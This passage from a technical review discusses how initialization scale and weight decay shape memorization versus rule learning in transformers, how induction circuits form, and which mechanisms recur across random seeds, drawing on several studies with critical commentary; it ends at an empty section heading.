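The vectors $e_k$, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are fixed embeddings. The first term represents memorization because it has a separate matrix $M_{ij}$ for every pair of anchors. The second represents rule learning because all pairs share $W_1$ and $W_2$.

Ali also uses the symbol $\gamma$, but for a factor that multiplies the standard deviation. If we call this factor $c$, the starting weights have standard deviation $c/\sqrt d$, so a small $c$ means small weights. The memorizing term is linear in $M_{ij}$, so the speed at which it is learned doesn't depend on $c$. The gradient of $W_1$ contains $W_2$ as a factor, and vice versa, so the shared term is learned at a speed proportional to $c^2$. With anchor embeddings of length 1, memorization is faster by a factor of $d/c^2$. At width $d = 64$, this factor is 100 for $c = 0.8$ and 256 for $c = 0.5$.

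The theorem is compatible with Yao and colleagues' analysis because the two describe different models. Yao and colleagues base their explanation on how the embeddings move early in training, whereas Ali keeps the embeddings fixed. Ali's model also gives memorization a direct path that a real transformer lacks. The comparisons differ too, since Yao and colleagues compare sequences that follow a rule with sequences that don't, while Ali compares two ways of fitting the same sequences.

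The simplified model is also seriously limited because, for a given key, the shared term always produces a multiple of the same vector, $W_1e_k$, so it cannot give the different answers that different anchor pairs require. The theorem therefore compares the speed of two terms but does not show that the slower one can learn the rule.

Ali's experiments are a more direct challenge to the advice to use small weights. They use a real two-layer transformer of width 64 and a harder version of the anchor task. Each of eight anchors stands for a random rearrangement of 16 keys, and the model trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs. With weight decay active for 5,000 steps at a favourable time, 12 seeds per setting gave these results:

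| Factor $c$ | Equivalent $\gamma$ | Seeds above 50% accuracy on held-out pairs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 12 of 12 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8 of 12 | 64% |

Here, smaller weights made rule learning less reliable. The range of scales is much narrower than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the task also differs. Each anchor rearranges all 16 keys, so every anchor has the same even distribution of answers, and the embeddings receive no early signal that separates the anchors. The missing signal could explain why small weights did not help, but testing this would require training the same model on both tasks over the same range of scales.

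### When weight decay matters

Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Without it, Ali's models failed on held-out pairs at every initialization scale tested. To find out when in training it matters, Ali applied it during different parts of a 20,000-step run with $c = 0.8$, mostly with three seeds per setting.

| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
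| 0–5,000 | 15% |
| 100–5,100 | 61% |
| 400–5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000–10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000–20,000 | 74% |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

Timing clearly matters, since every row except the first has the same total decay. The table doesn't support Ali's conclusion that weight decay during the first quarter of training does nothing. The period from step 400 to 5,400 shares 92% of its steps with the period from 0 to 5,000, but only the later one works. Strong decay in the first few hundred steps may do harm, or decay in the few hundred steps after step 5,000 may be important. Ali moved the start and end together, so the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The 74% for the last period also conflicts with the theorem, which predicts that decay so late has no effect.

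Under the paper's update rule, 5,000 steps of decay would shrink the weights by only about 6% in total, which seems too little to explain such large effects. The code may apply stronger decay than the paper describes.

Too much decay also prevented rule learning. Ali measured condensation in the value matrices by their effective number of directions, which is at most 64 and falls as condensation increases. After 20% of training, this number was 42 without decay, 33 at the best decay strength and 22 at the highest. Final accuracies were 14%, 93% and 11%, respectively, so more condensation is not always better.

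The advantage of decay in the middle of training also appeared with four layers and with SGD instead of Adam, but not on SCAN, where no schedule produced any fully correct sequences. SCAN tests commands such as "jump twice" after the model has seen "jump" only on its own.

### The connection to grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) attribute this delay in a one-layer transformer to the feed-forward layer memorizing the training examples before attention learns to focus on the relevant tokens. The gradient of an attention score is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss, so a 10,000-fold drop in the loss lowers this limit 100-fold. After memorization, attention can therefore hardly improve until weight decay has weakened the memorized solution, and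 weaker decay makes the delay longer.

This account concerns weight decay rather than initialization scale. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the scale affects whether grokking occurs. Hidajat and colleagues describe theories in which the delay arises because the weights change relatively little at first and the model starts learning new features only late in training. Large starting weights favour that early phase, which suggests a link between initialization scale and the delay, but the anchor experiments do not test it.

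Ali's timing results do not apply to grokking. On addition modulo 67, the model generalized after about 700 steps with constant weight decay, but took about 3,500 steps with weight decay only in the middle of training.

### Evidence from larger language models

In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) combined smaller initial weights with stronger weight decay.

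| Model and training data | $\gamma$ | Weight decay | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens | 0.5 → 1 | 0.1 → 1 | 21.8 → 40.2 |
| 2.4 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 0.5 → 0.58 | 0.1 → 1 | 52.8 → 63.8 |

Average scores on 15 benchmarks rose by 4.6 and 3.4 points. But weight decay also increased tenfold in both comparisons, so the gains may not come from initialization alone. In the larger model, $\gamma$ hardly changed. Small weights had caused sudden jumps in the loss, so the researchers chose a moderate value and added extra normalization.

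A later study, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, compares $\gamma = 0.5$ with $\gamma = 1$ directly. The smaller weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. Two parts of the architecture were limiting the benefit:

- **The constant in normalization.** RMSNorm adds a small constant, usually $10^{-5}$, to the mean square of a vector's entries before taking the square root and dividing. At width 2,048 and $\gamma = 1$, this mean square is only about $2.4\times10^{-7}$, so the constant dominates and the normalized vector has about 15% of its intended size. Reducing the constant to $10^{-12}$ lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.038.
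- **Attention sinks.** With $\gamma = 1$, the first token's average share of attention was about 11 percentage points higher. Adding a learned gate to each head's output reduced the sinks and lowered the loss by a further 0.047.

Neither change had much effect at $\gamma = 0.5$. Values of $\gamma$ above 1 made the loss worse because the layers add too little to the residual stream early in training. At $\gamma = 1$, the weights first condensed and later spread into more directions, as in the small models.

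With both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5 to 25.0. Its GSM8K score rose from 2.7 to 7.6, but its score also rose on TriviaQA, which mostly tests recall of facts, from 8.8 to 13.0. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it gained only 1.3 points. These results suggest that small starting weights can improve language models in general, but they do not show a shift from memorizing to reasoning. Benchmark scores also cannot show whether a model has learned the kind of rule found in the anchor task.

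## How the starting weights affect which heads form an induction circuit

The initialization scale is one setting for the whole model, but the individual random weights might also matter by determining which attention heads take on which roles. The induction circuit is a good place to look for this effect because researchers know what each of its parts does and can measure those functions in every head.

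### Heads within a layer are interchangeable

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that renumbering the heads in an attention layer only reorders a sum, because the layer adds up their outputs. A layer with 12 heads can therefore be numbered in about 479 million ways ($12!$) without changing the function it computes. This symmetry holds only within a layer, because heads in different layers receive different inputs.

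Training preserves this symmetry. If two heads swap all their starting matrices and nothing else changes, each receives the gradients the other would have received and ends up in the other's role. Averaged over many random initializations, every head in a layer is therefore equally likely to become an induction head. In a single run, two heads with identical starting matrices stay identical whatever the data and its order, unless dropout treats them differently. Heads therefore need different starting weights to develop different roles, though the data can affect which of these random differences matter.

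Each head also has a continuous symmetry. Multiplying its query matrix by any invertible matrix $M$ and its key matrix by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves every attention score unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a similar symmetry for the value and output matrices. Two models can therefore contain the same circuit with very different weights, so researchers usually identify induction heads by where they attend.

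### Three parts that have to form together

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one image, whose label the model had to predict. Labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the earlier copy of the image and copy the label that followed it. At first it gave both labels about equal probability, for an accuracy of 50%. After a plateau, the loss fell sharply as induction heads formed.

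The researchers used clamping to find out what the model had to learn during the plateau. They replaced some of its activations with ideal values throughout training and let everything else learn as usual. If a plateau remains, the rest of the model probably still contains several parts that depend on one another.

| Computation supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | long plateau, then a sharp drop |
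| Attention to the previous token | almost the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | plateau, then a drop that took less than half as long |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a quick drop |
| First layer's contribution and copying | close to a smooth exponential decline |
| First layer's contribution and matching | smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that an induction circuit has three parts that interact during learning:

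1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies its content forward.
2. A head in the second layer matches the current token with that copied content.
3. The same second-layer head copies the token it finds to the output.

Earlier work focused on the first two parts. The third depends on different properties of the data. Adding more image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, while adding more labels slowed the copying but not the matching.

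The plateau arises because the parts are useful only in combination. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the product of three learned vectors. If each factor is a single number of size $a$ and the target is 1, gradient flow on half the squared error gives $da/dt \approx a^2$ while $a$ is small. Starting from $a=0.01$, the product takes about 100 units of time to form. With two factors, the equation is $da/dt \approx a$ and the product forms in about 5 units.

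Under the same equation, a small random advantage can grow. If two separate circuits start at 0.010 and 0.011, the second is nearly complete at time 90, when the first has reached only 0.1. In the simplified models of head specialization, small starting differences between heads also grew until the heads separated.

### Heads that learn at different speeds

Singh and colleagues tested whether some heads start with an advantage. They trained the model from the same initialization eight times, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off. Every head could learn the task alone, but some learned faster than others. Head 3 was the fastest, and it was also the first and strongest induction head when all eight trained together. Across five initializations, heads that learned faster alone tended to become stronger in the full model, although the correlation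 was imperfect.

The order of the remaining heads was harder to predict. Head 1 emerged second in the full model but was the third slowest when trained alone. Once Head 3 forms, it changes what the other heads can still contribute. The model also ended up with far more induction heads than it needed. Head 3 alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven heads without it.

Another experiment shows that the starting weights also affect how a circuit works internally. The researchers trained models from three seeds, froze the trained first layer of each, and trained a new second layer on top, always starting it from the first seed's weights. The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with either of the others, although all three models had learned to attend to the previous token. This is probably because a first layer learns to write information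 in directions that suit the second layer it trains with, and these directions depend on the starting weights.

### Reducing training to a few coordinates

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe the same process with a few numbers instead of full weight matrices. Each number, or coordinate, measures the strength of one simple action, such as attending to the previous position. They prove that if a model's weights start as a combination of these actions, the average gradient over all data keeps them within the set of such combinations, which is called an invariant manifold.

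A model with two layers and one head per layer has 28 coordinates. In a task where it had to complete a pair of tokens shown earlier in the sequence, only four of them grew appreciably:

- $\alpha$: the first head attends to the previous position.
- $\beta$: the second head looks for a position whose previous token matches the current one.
- $\gamma$: the output layer predicts the token that the second head found.
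- $\delta$: the output layer predicts a memorized partner of the current token.

The first three coordinates form an induction circuit and correspond closely to the three parts that clamping revealed. Keeping only these three gave 75% accuracy on tokens that the model could not have memorized, compared with 77% for the full model. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy to 5% or less.

The fourth coordinate, $\delta$, grows first and delays the others. Some tokens in the task usually appear with the same partner, so the model can predict the partner without using the context. Once it does this reliably, its error on those examples is close to zero, and they contribute almost nothing to the gradient of the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of examples with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and let $f_v$ be the share of the remaining examples in which the correct answer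 differs from the usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that memorization multiplies the gradient of the induction circuit by approximately

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 10%, the gradient falls to 19% of its original size. Hidajat and colleagues' explanation of grokking involves a similar effect, in which memorized answers leave attention with little gradient. By contrast, showing the relevant pair $b$ times in a long context makes the gradient of the induction circuit about $b$ times as large.

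### Three possible circuits in a three-layer model

A two-layer model with one head per layer, such as the one in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), has only one place for the circuit. With three layers, there are three possibilities:

| Circuit | Previous-token head | Induction head | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | layer 1 | layer 2 | $\alpha,\ \beta,\ \gamma$ |
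| 1–3 | layer 1 | layer 3 | $\alpha,\ \beta',\ \gamma'$ |
| 2–3 | layer 2 | layer 3 | $\alpha',\ \beta'',\ \gamma'$ |

Musat and colleagues trained such a model from several thousand starting points. They started $\beta$ and $\beta''$ at random values between 0 and 0.6 and every other coordinate at zero, then trained only the seven coordinates in the table. All tokens were rare, so memorization could not help. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and called the one with the lowest loss the winner.

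The starting values of $\beta$ and $\beta''$ determined which circuit won, but a large starting value did not always favour a circuit that contained that coordinate. Circuit 2–3, which contains $\beta''$, tended to win when $\beta''$ started large. However, a large $\beta$ favoured circuit 1–3, which doesn't contain $\beta$. Circuit 1–2, which contains $\beta$, seemed to need a large $\beta''$ as well.

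The region of starting values where circuit 2–3 wins has very sharp boundaries with the regions where the other circuits win, so a tiny change in the starting values can switch the winner. The boundary between the regions for circuits 1–2 and 1–3 is not sharp. These two circuits both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so they can grow together. Circuit 2–3 conflicts with both because it requires different behaviour from the same layers. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta''$ helps circuit 1–2 indirectly by strengthening circuit 2–3, which then holds back circuit 1–3. They did not test this with an intervention, but the 12 training runs they plot seem to support it.

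The shared coordinate may also explain part of the effect of $\beta$. The gradient of $\alpha$ contains $\beta$ as a factor, so a large $\beta$ helps layer 1 become a previous-token head early, and circuit 1–3 can then use that head. This doesn't explain why layer 3 often becomes the induction head instead of layer 2.

The proof that training stays within the coordinates rests on six assumptions:

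1. Pairs of associated tokens are interchangeable, so no pair plays a special role in the data.
2. Each group of related tokens appears at a random position.
3. Rare tokens get new embeddings in every sequence.
4. The embeddings of common tokens are fixed, equally long, perpendicular to each other and to the position vectors, and average to zero.
5. The product of each head's query and key matrices trains as a single matrix.
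6. Each head has fixed value and output matrices, which write to a separate part of the residual stream.

The main analysis also leaves out feed-forward layers and normalization. Musat and colleagues consider the sixth assumption their main simplification, and only sketch how the theory might work with trainable values. This assumption also removes a known effect of the starting weights. In the frozen-layer experiment, the seed affected where the first layer wrote its information, but in the main analysis those locations are fixed in advance.

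The starting points were unusual too. At width 256, random weights with variance $1/d$ would typically produce coordinates of about 0.06 or less in magnitude, with either sign. Most of the tested values were much larger, all were positive, and the other five coordinates started at exactly zero. The experiment shows that starting weights can select a circuit, but not how often ordinary random weights do so. The theory has a similar gap, because the authors prove that a model that starts on the manifold stays there, but not that other models move toward it. In their experiments, ordinary weights did become more aligned with the manifold during training.

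### The same starting layers in a language model

Fittschen and colleagues studied LLaMA-style language models with 127 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. Some of the models went through pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on other data before the main training on English. Between the two phases, they discarded the embeddings, the unembedding matrix and the tokenizer, and kept only the attention and feed-forward layers, which they call the body.

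To find induction heads, each model was given sequences of 128 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repetition, it gave on average more than 30% of its attention to the token that had followed the current token the first time.

They then trained the same body three times with different seeds, which changed the new embeddings, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Overlap here means the number of heads that two runs share, divided by the number found in at least one of them.

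| Pre-pretraining data | Different induction heads across the three runs | Heads found in all three | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random body) | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Shuffle-Dyck, a formal language of brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| English part-of-speech tags | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| English text | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |

A random body led to completely different induction heads in each run. The English and part-of-speech bodies already contained induction heads, and the models kept using them when trained on new English text. The Shuffle-Dyck body serves as a control because it had also been trained but had no induction heads. Its later runs formed them in different places. Prior training alone is therefore not enough to make induction heads appear in the same positions across runs; the body must already contain an induction circuit.

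The three runs produced twelve heads in total, an average of four per run, with no overlap. This is weak evidence of randomness, because picking four of the 144 heads at random for each run would give no overlap 71% of the time. A better test compares the attention scores of all 144 heads, and their correlation between runs was only 0.01. Both results rule out a strong effect of the random body under these conditions, but three runs could miss a weak one.

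### Transplanting the circuit

After 10 million words of the main training, the model pre-pretrained on English also had 45% lower perplexity than a model that started from random weights. To test whether the induction circuit caused this, Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of the pre-pretrained model, the donor, into a randomly initialized model. They also replaced the same parts of the donor with random weights. The table shows how much of the donor's advantage each model had after 30 million words.

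| Parts | Copied into a random model | Re-drawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% | 28% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% | 14% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads only | 15% | 59% |
| Six random heads only | −12% | 97% |

The first layer and the six circuit heads contain only 7.7% of the model's parameters but account for most of the advantage. Neither group works well alone, because the six heads depend on signals from the first layer.

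One of those signals is a constant vector, which the first feed-forward layer adds at every position. A previous-token head has to find its target by position, whatever the token there is. If its query and key both come from the constant vector, rotary embeddings make the score depend only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two tokens:

$$s(\Delta)=\sum_{p=1}^{32}A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

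Each term comes from one pair of query and key entries, which the rotary embedding rotates by an angle $\theta_p$ per position. The learned weights set each term's strength $A_p$ and shift $\varphi_p$. In the donor, the fast-rotating pairs produce a peak at a distance of one token. The slow-rotating pairs lower the score by about the same amount at every distance, so only the previous token keeps a positive score. Without the fast pairs, the attention one of these heads gave to the previous token fell from 0.99 to 0.08.

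In an untrained gated feed-forward layer, the neurons' contributions to such a constant mostly cancel. In the donor, about 77% of the neurons in the first feed-forward layer push in the same direction. The previous-token head and the induction head the researchers examined both still worked when they replaced that layer's output with its average, but neither worked when they set the output to zero.

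### A circuit built by hand

The transplanted weights could have carried some knowledge of English along with the circuit. To exclude this, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit directly into random starting weights. They placed it in the same heads as the donor's circuit and used measurements of the donor, but copied none of its weights. The circuit has four components:

1. Three heads in the first layer copy the current token's identity into a fixed part of the residual stream.
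2. The first feed-forward layer writes the constant vector.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and store that token's identity separately.
4. Four induction heads match the current token with the stored identities and copy the token that followed.

Before any training, the four induction heads already gave 74–81% of their attention to the correct token in the random-token test. After 30 million words, the model given only this circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5 over three seeds, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for random weights. The circuit alone is therefore enough to explain the donor's advantage at that point. The induction heads also remained where the researchers had placed them.

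Most of the advantage disappeared after models with random starting weights formed their own induction heads, at about 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, the English donor's perplexity was only about 1% lower than that of a model with random starting weights, which is within the variation between seeds. In these models, the starting weights strongly affected when and where the circuit formed but had almost no lasting effect on perplexity. Fittschen and colleagues tested transplanted and hand-built circuits only at 30 million words and only in this architecture.

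### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Musat and colleagues conclude that the initialization determines which circuit wins, whereas Fittschen and colleagues write that it doesn't determine where the heads form. The two studies use "initialization" differently. In the three-layer model, the embeddings are fixed by design, and the researchers directly set the coordinates that the circuits use. In the language model, "initialization" means only the random body, although the embeddings are also starting weights and the researchers re-drew them for every run. A head's first attention scores depend on the embeddings as well as its own matrices, so the same head can have a promising start with one set of embeddings and a poor one with another.

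In the language model, changing the seed changed the data order and the tokenizer as well as the starting weights, so any of the three could have affected which heads formed the circuit. Singh and colleagues report little or no difference when they changed only the data order, which suggests that starting weights mattered more in their small model. However, their task has only 78,400 different training sequences, and data order could matter more in natural language.

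The size of the starting preference differs as well. The coordinates in the three-layer model were mostly far larger than random weights would produce, and only three circuits were possible. In the language model, 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers could form a circuit, and a random body gives each pair at most a slight advantage. When the body already contains a strong circuit, however, the circuit stays in the same heads despite new embeddings and a new data order. The two studies are compatible if strong starting preferences decide the outcome and other random factors can override weak ones.

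### What a weights-only test would need

No experiment described here isolates the effect of ordinary random starting weights in a full language model. Such a test would need three groups of runs, all with the same tokenizer, training data and settings:

1. **Same weights, different data order.** All starting weights stay fixed, including the embeddings. If the same heads form the circuit more often than chance predicts, the starting weights help to select them.
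2. **Different weights, same data order.** Comparing head numbers within a layer would be meaningless here, because the numbering is arbitrary. Researchers could instead compare which layers contain the circuit and when it forms, or test whether a measurement of the starting weights predicts which head wins.
3. **Exact repeats.** Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small changes early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge. Rounding differences between runs on the same hardware could therefore move a circuit, and repeats would show how often this happens.

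Some suitable models already exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides language models trained from several seeds, including 160-million-parameter models that share their starting weights but not their data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used two additional models that share their data order but not their starting weights.

The hand-built circuit could then help measure how strong a starting preference must be to determine which heads form the induction circuit. Its weights are added to random ones, so researchers could gradually weaken the added part and retrain with several data orders. They could then compare the strength at which induction heads begin to form in different places with the preferences that ordinary random weights create by chance.

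## Which learned mechanisms recur across random seeds

Two training runs with different seeds can be alike in some respects and different in others. There are four levels at which a mechanism may recur, illustrated here with the induction circuit:

| Level | What the two runs share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss, accuracy and answers | Both continue repeated sequences |
| Algorithm | The steps of the computation | Both find an earlier copy of the current token and copy what followed it |
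| Layer and time | Where in the model and when in training it forms | Both form an induction head in layer 5 at about step 1,000 |
| Heads and weights | The individual components | Both use the same head, with similar weights |

Runs with different seeds can match at one level and still differ at the next. Most multi-seed studies change the starting weights and the data order together, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

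### Behaviour and loss

*PolyPythias* covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has its own starting weights and training batches. The code shuffles documents before joining them into sequences, so the sequences also differ between runs.

Benchmark accuracy was consistent across seeds, apart from two outliers, but runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because all the models began with the same wrong default answers. By step 10,000 it had settled near 0.5. For four-choice questions with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs choose the same answer about 63% of the time.

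The models' internal representations developed similarly across seeds. Small classifiers were trained to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and named entities, from the token vectors. Their scores began to improve around step 1,000 and were mostly stable by step 10,000. The same information therefore becomes available at similar times, but the models may compute it in different ways.

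Both outliers were among the ten runs with 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. The researchers summarized each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, whereas the outliers skipped one state and later fell back to an earlier one. The outliers departed from the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped. However, reliably predicting a run's final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method is not yet a practical early warning.

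Failures can be much more common under another training recipe. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, changing only the initialization and the data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three, which Oskin counts as not having converged, ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin used batches of 16 sequences, compared with 1,024 for the Pythia models. The smaller batches may have made training less stable, but the recipes also differ in other ways.

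The failed models looked easier to interpret. On Oskin's measure of how well a neuron's weights identify the inputs that activate it, they scored 41 to 49, while the successful models scored 34 to 38. The failed models' early-layer representations were also less than half as varied, so their neurons had less to distinguish. A study that selected runs by how clear their mechanisms looked would therefore favour failed models. Oskin avoided this by excluding runs based on quality alone, before calculating any interpretability score.

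### Two algorithms for modular addition

Modular addition is the best-known case in which transformers seem to learn different algorithms for one task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to take two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 58 and output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 59. They compared models with ordinary attention to models whose attention was held constant throughout training.

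Both kinds of model place the numbers on circles, with the number $a$ at angle $ka$. They use several circles with different frequencies $k$, each a multiple of $2\pi/59$. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles using products such as

$$\cos(k(a+b)) = \cos(ka)\cos(kb) - \sin(ka)\sin(kb).$$

Zhong and colleagues attribute the multiplication to attention, which multiplies a token's value by a weight that depends on other tokens. With constant attention, the layer can only average the two points:

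$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos ka+\cos kb\\ \sin ka+\sin kb\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}2\right)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{k(a+b)}2\\[2pt] \sin\frac{k(a+b)}2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average lies along half the required angle, and the feed-forward layer then doubles the angle. This is the Pizza algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives its score for a possible answer $c$ at one frequency, which the Clock's score matches except for the first factor:

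$$\text{Clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a-b)}2\right)\right|\cos(k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm weak when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of a circle. For $a = 30$ and $b = 0$, the factor is only 0.03 at the lowest frequency, but almost 1 at twice that frequency. A model that uses several circles can therefore still compute the answer.

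The two algorithms also differ in their gradients. The Pizza averages the two numbers' vectors first, so the same small change to either vector affects its output equally, which is not true of the Clock.

Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza circuit depended on how far its attention could depart from uniform, which Zhong and colleagues controlled with a parameter. The difference therefore came mainly from the architecture and training settings, not the seed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Zhong and colleagues also found both circuits in a single network.

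Later work disputes whether these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes one more abstract description that covers the various circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that models with uniform and with trainable attention carry out the same algorithm using equivalent representations. Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Both formulas combine evidence from several circles to select $c$, but they predict different scores for the same pair of numbers. Whether an algorithm recurs therefore depends on how closely two computations must match to count as the same.

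### Layer and time

Learned mechanisms often emerge at similar times in training across seeds, even when their location in the model differs. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for heads that attend from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, and compared nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model.

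In every run, attention to this word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. These are *PolyPythias* models, whose batches differed between runs as well as their starting weights, although Rivière and Trott describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens. The starting weights may therefore not be the reason the layer varied.

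It is also uncertain whether these heads all do the same job. In the test sentences, the word that settles the noun's meaning always comes directly before it, so an ordinary previous-token head would also score highly. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the original model by adding words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the model's two main heads still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of". They did not report this check, or the effect of disabling the heads, for the other seeds.

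The shared timing has more than one possible explanation. *PolyPythias* notes that induction heads and several other circuits also emerge in Pythia models from about step 1,000, regardless of model size. The data may make these mechanisms learnable in a fixed order. The learning-rate schedule may also explain the timing, since all the runs share it and their representations change fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaks. Repeating the runs with a longer warm-up would help distinguish the two explanations.

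In a very small model, the layer that holds a mechanism can also differ between seeds. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. In the usual solution, the second layer gives this bracket at least 98% of its attention. In harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

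One other seed reached similar accuracy with specialized attention in the first layer instead. Sharma and colleagues call this a qualitatively different circuit and leave open how many solutions exist. They found the same kind of variation when they trained four seeds to make a verb agree with its subject, all of which reached more than 99% accuracy. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also used the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they blocked the connection in both layers.

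### Which heads do the work

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four seeds of an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. The seeds differed in starting weights and the order of training batches. For each token in its context, they measured how changes to each head's weights affect the prediction of that token compared with the overall loss. They then projected the resulting 16 numbers per token, one for each head, onto a two-dimensional map.

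The maps looked very similar across the four seeds. Word beginnings, word endings, repeated sequences and spaces were in corresponding regions, and the maps developed similarly during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall organization recurs, although the heads that handle tasks such as induction differ across seeds. This difference in heads is less significant than it sounds, because an induction head in a two-layer model has to be in the second layer, where the head numbers are arbitrary.

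In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) avoid the numbering problem by matching heads on their attention patterns. They trained 26 GPT-style configurations with 2 to 12 layers, using 50 seeds for most and five for the 12-layer models. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer of another run for the head with the most similar attention matrix, measured by cosine similarity over 100 prompts. A head's stability is its average similarity to its best matches across runs.

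In an 8-layer model, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.7 in the fifth. Middle layers were also the least stable in other deep models. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches across layers, most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth, but the matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out.

These scores need a baseline, because any two causal attention patterns have something in common. A head with uniform attention and a perfect previous-token head do quite different things, yet for a prompt of $n$ tokens their attention matrices have a cosine similarity of

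$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}{n}}.$$

Bali and colleagues found that stability falls as prompts lengthen from 5 to 50 tokens. Some of that fall may come from the baseline, which drops from 0.68 to 0.30 over the same range. Heads in the first and last layers also resemble their neighbours more, so each has more possible matches in another run. Their high stability therefore does not necessarily mean that every specialized head recurs.

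Replacing Adam with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, increased stability in the deeper models and left perplexity almost unchanged. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, so Bali and colleagues suggest that limiting weight growth makes heads more alike across seeds. But smaller query weights can also make attention more uniform, and uniform patterns look alike even when the heads have different roles. Testing whether matched heads share a role would require comparing their effects on the model's predictions.

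Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. An older study, *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023), compared 25 seeds of BERT and instead found attention weights more consistent than representations. It also found shallow layers more consistent than deep ones. The two studies used different models and measures, and the ranking of attention against representations depends on such choices. Bali and colleagues used cosine similarity for attention but a different index for the residual stream, while Ren and colleagues trained an invertible network to map one model's representations onto another's.

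### Same accuracy, different numbers of heads

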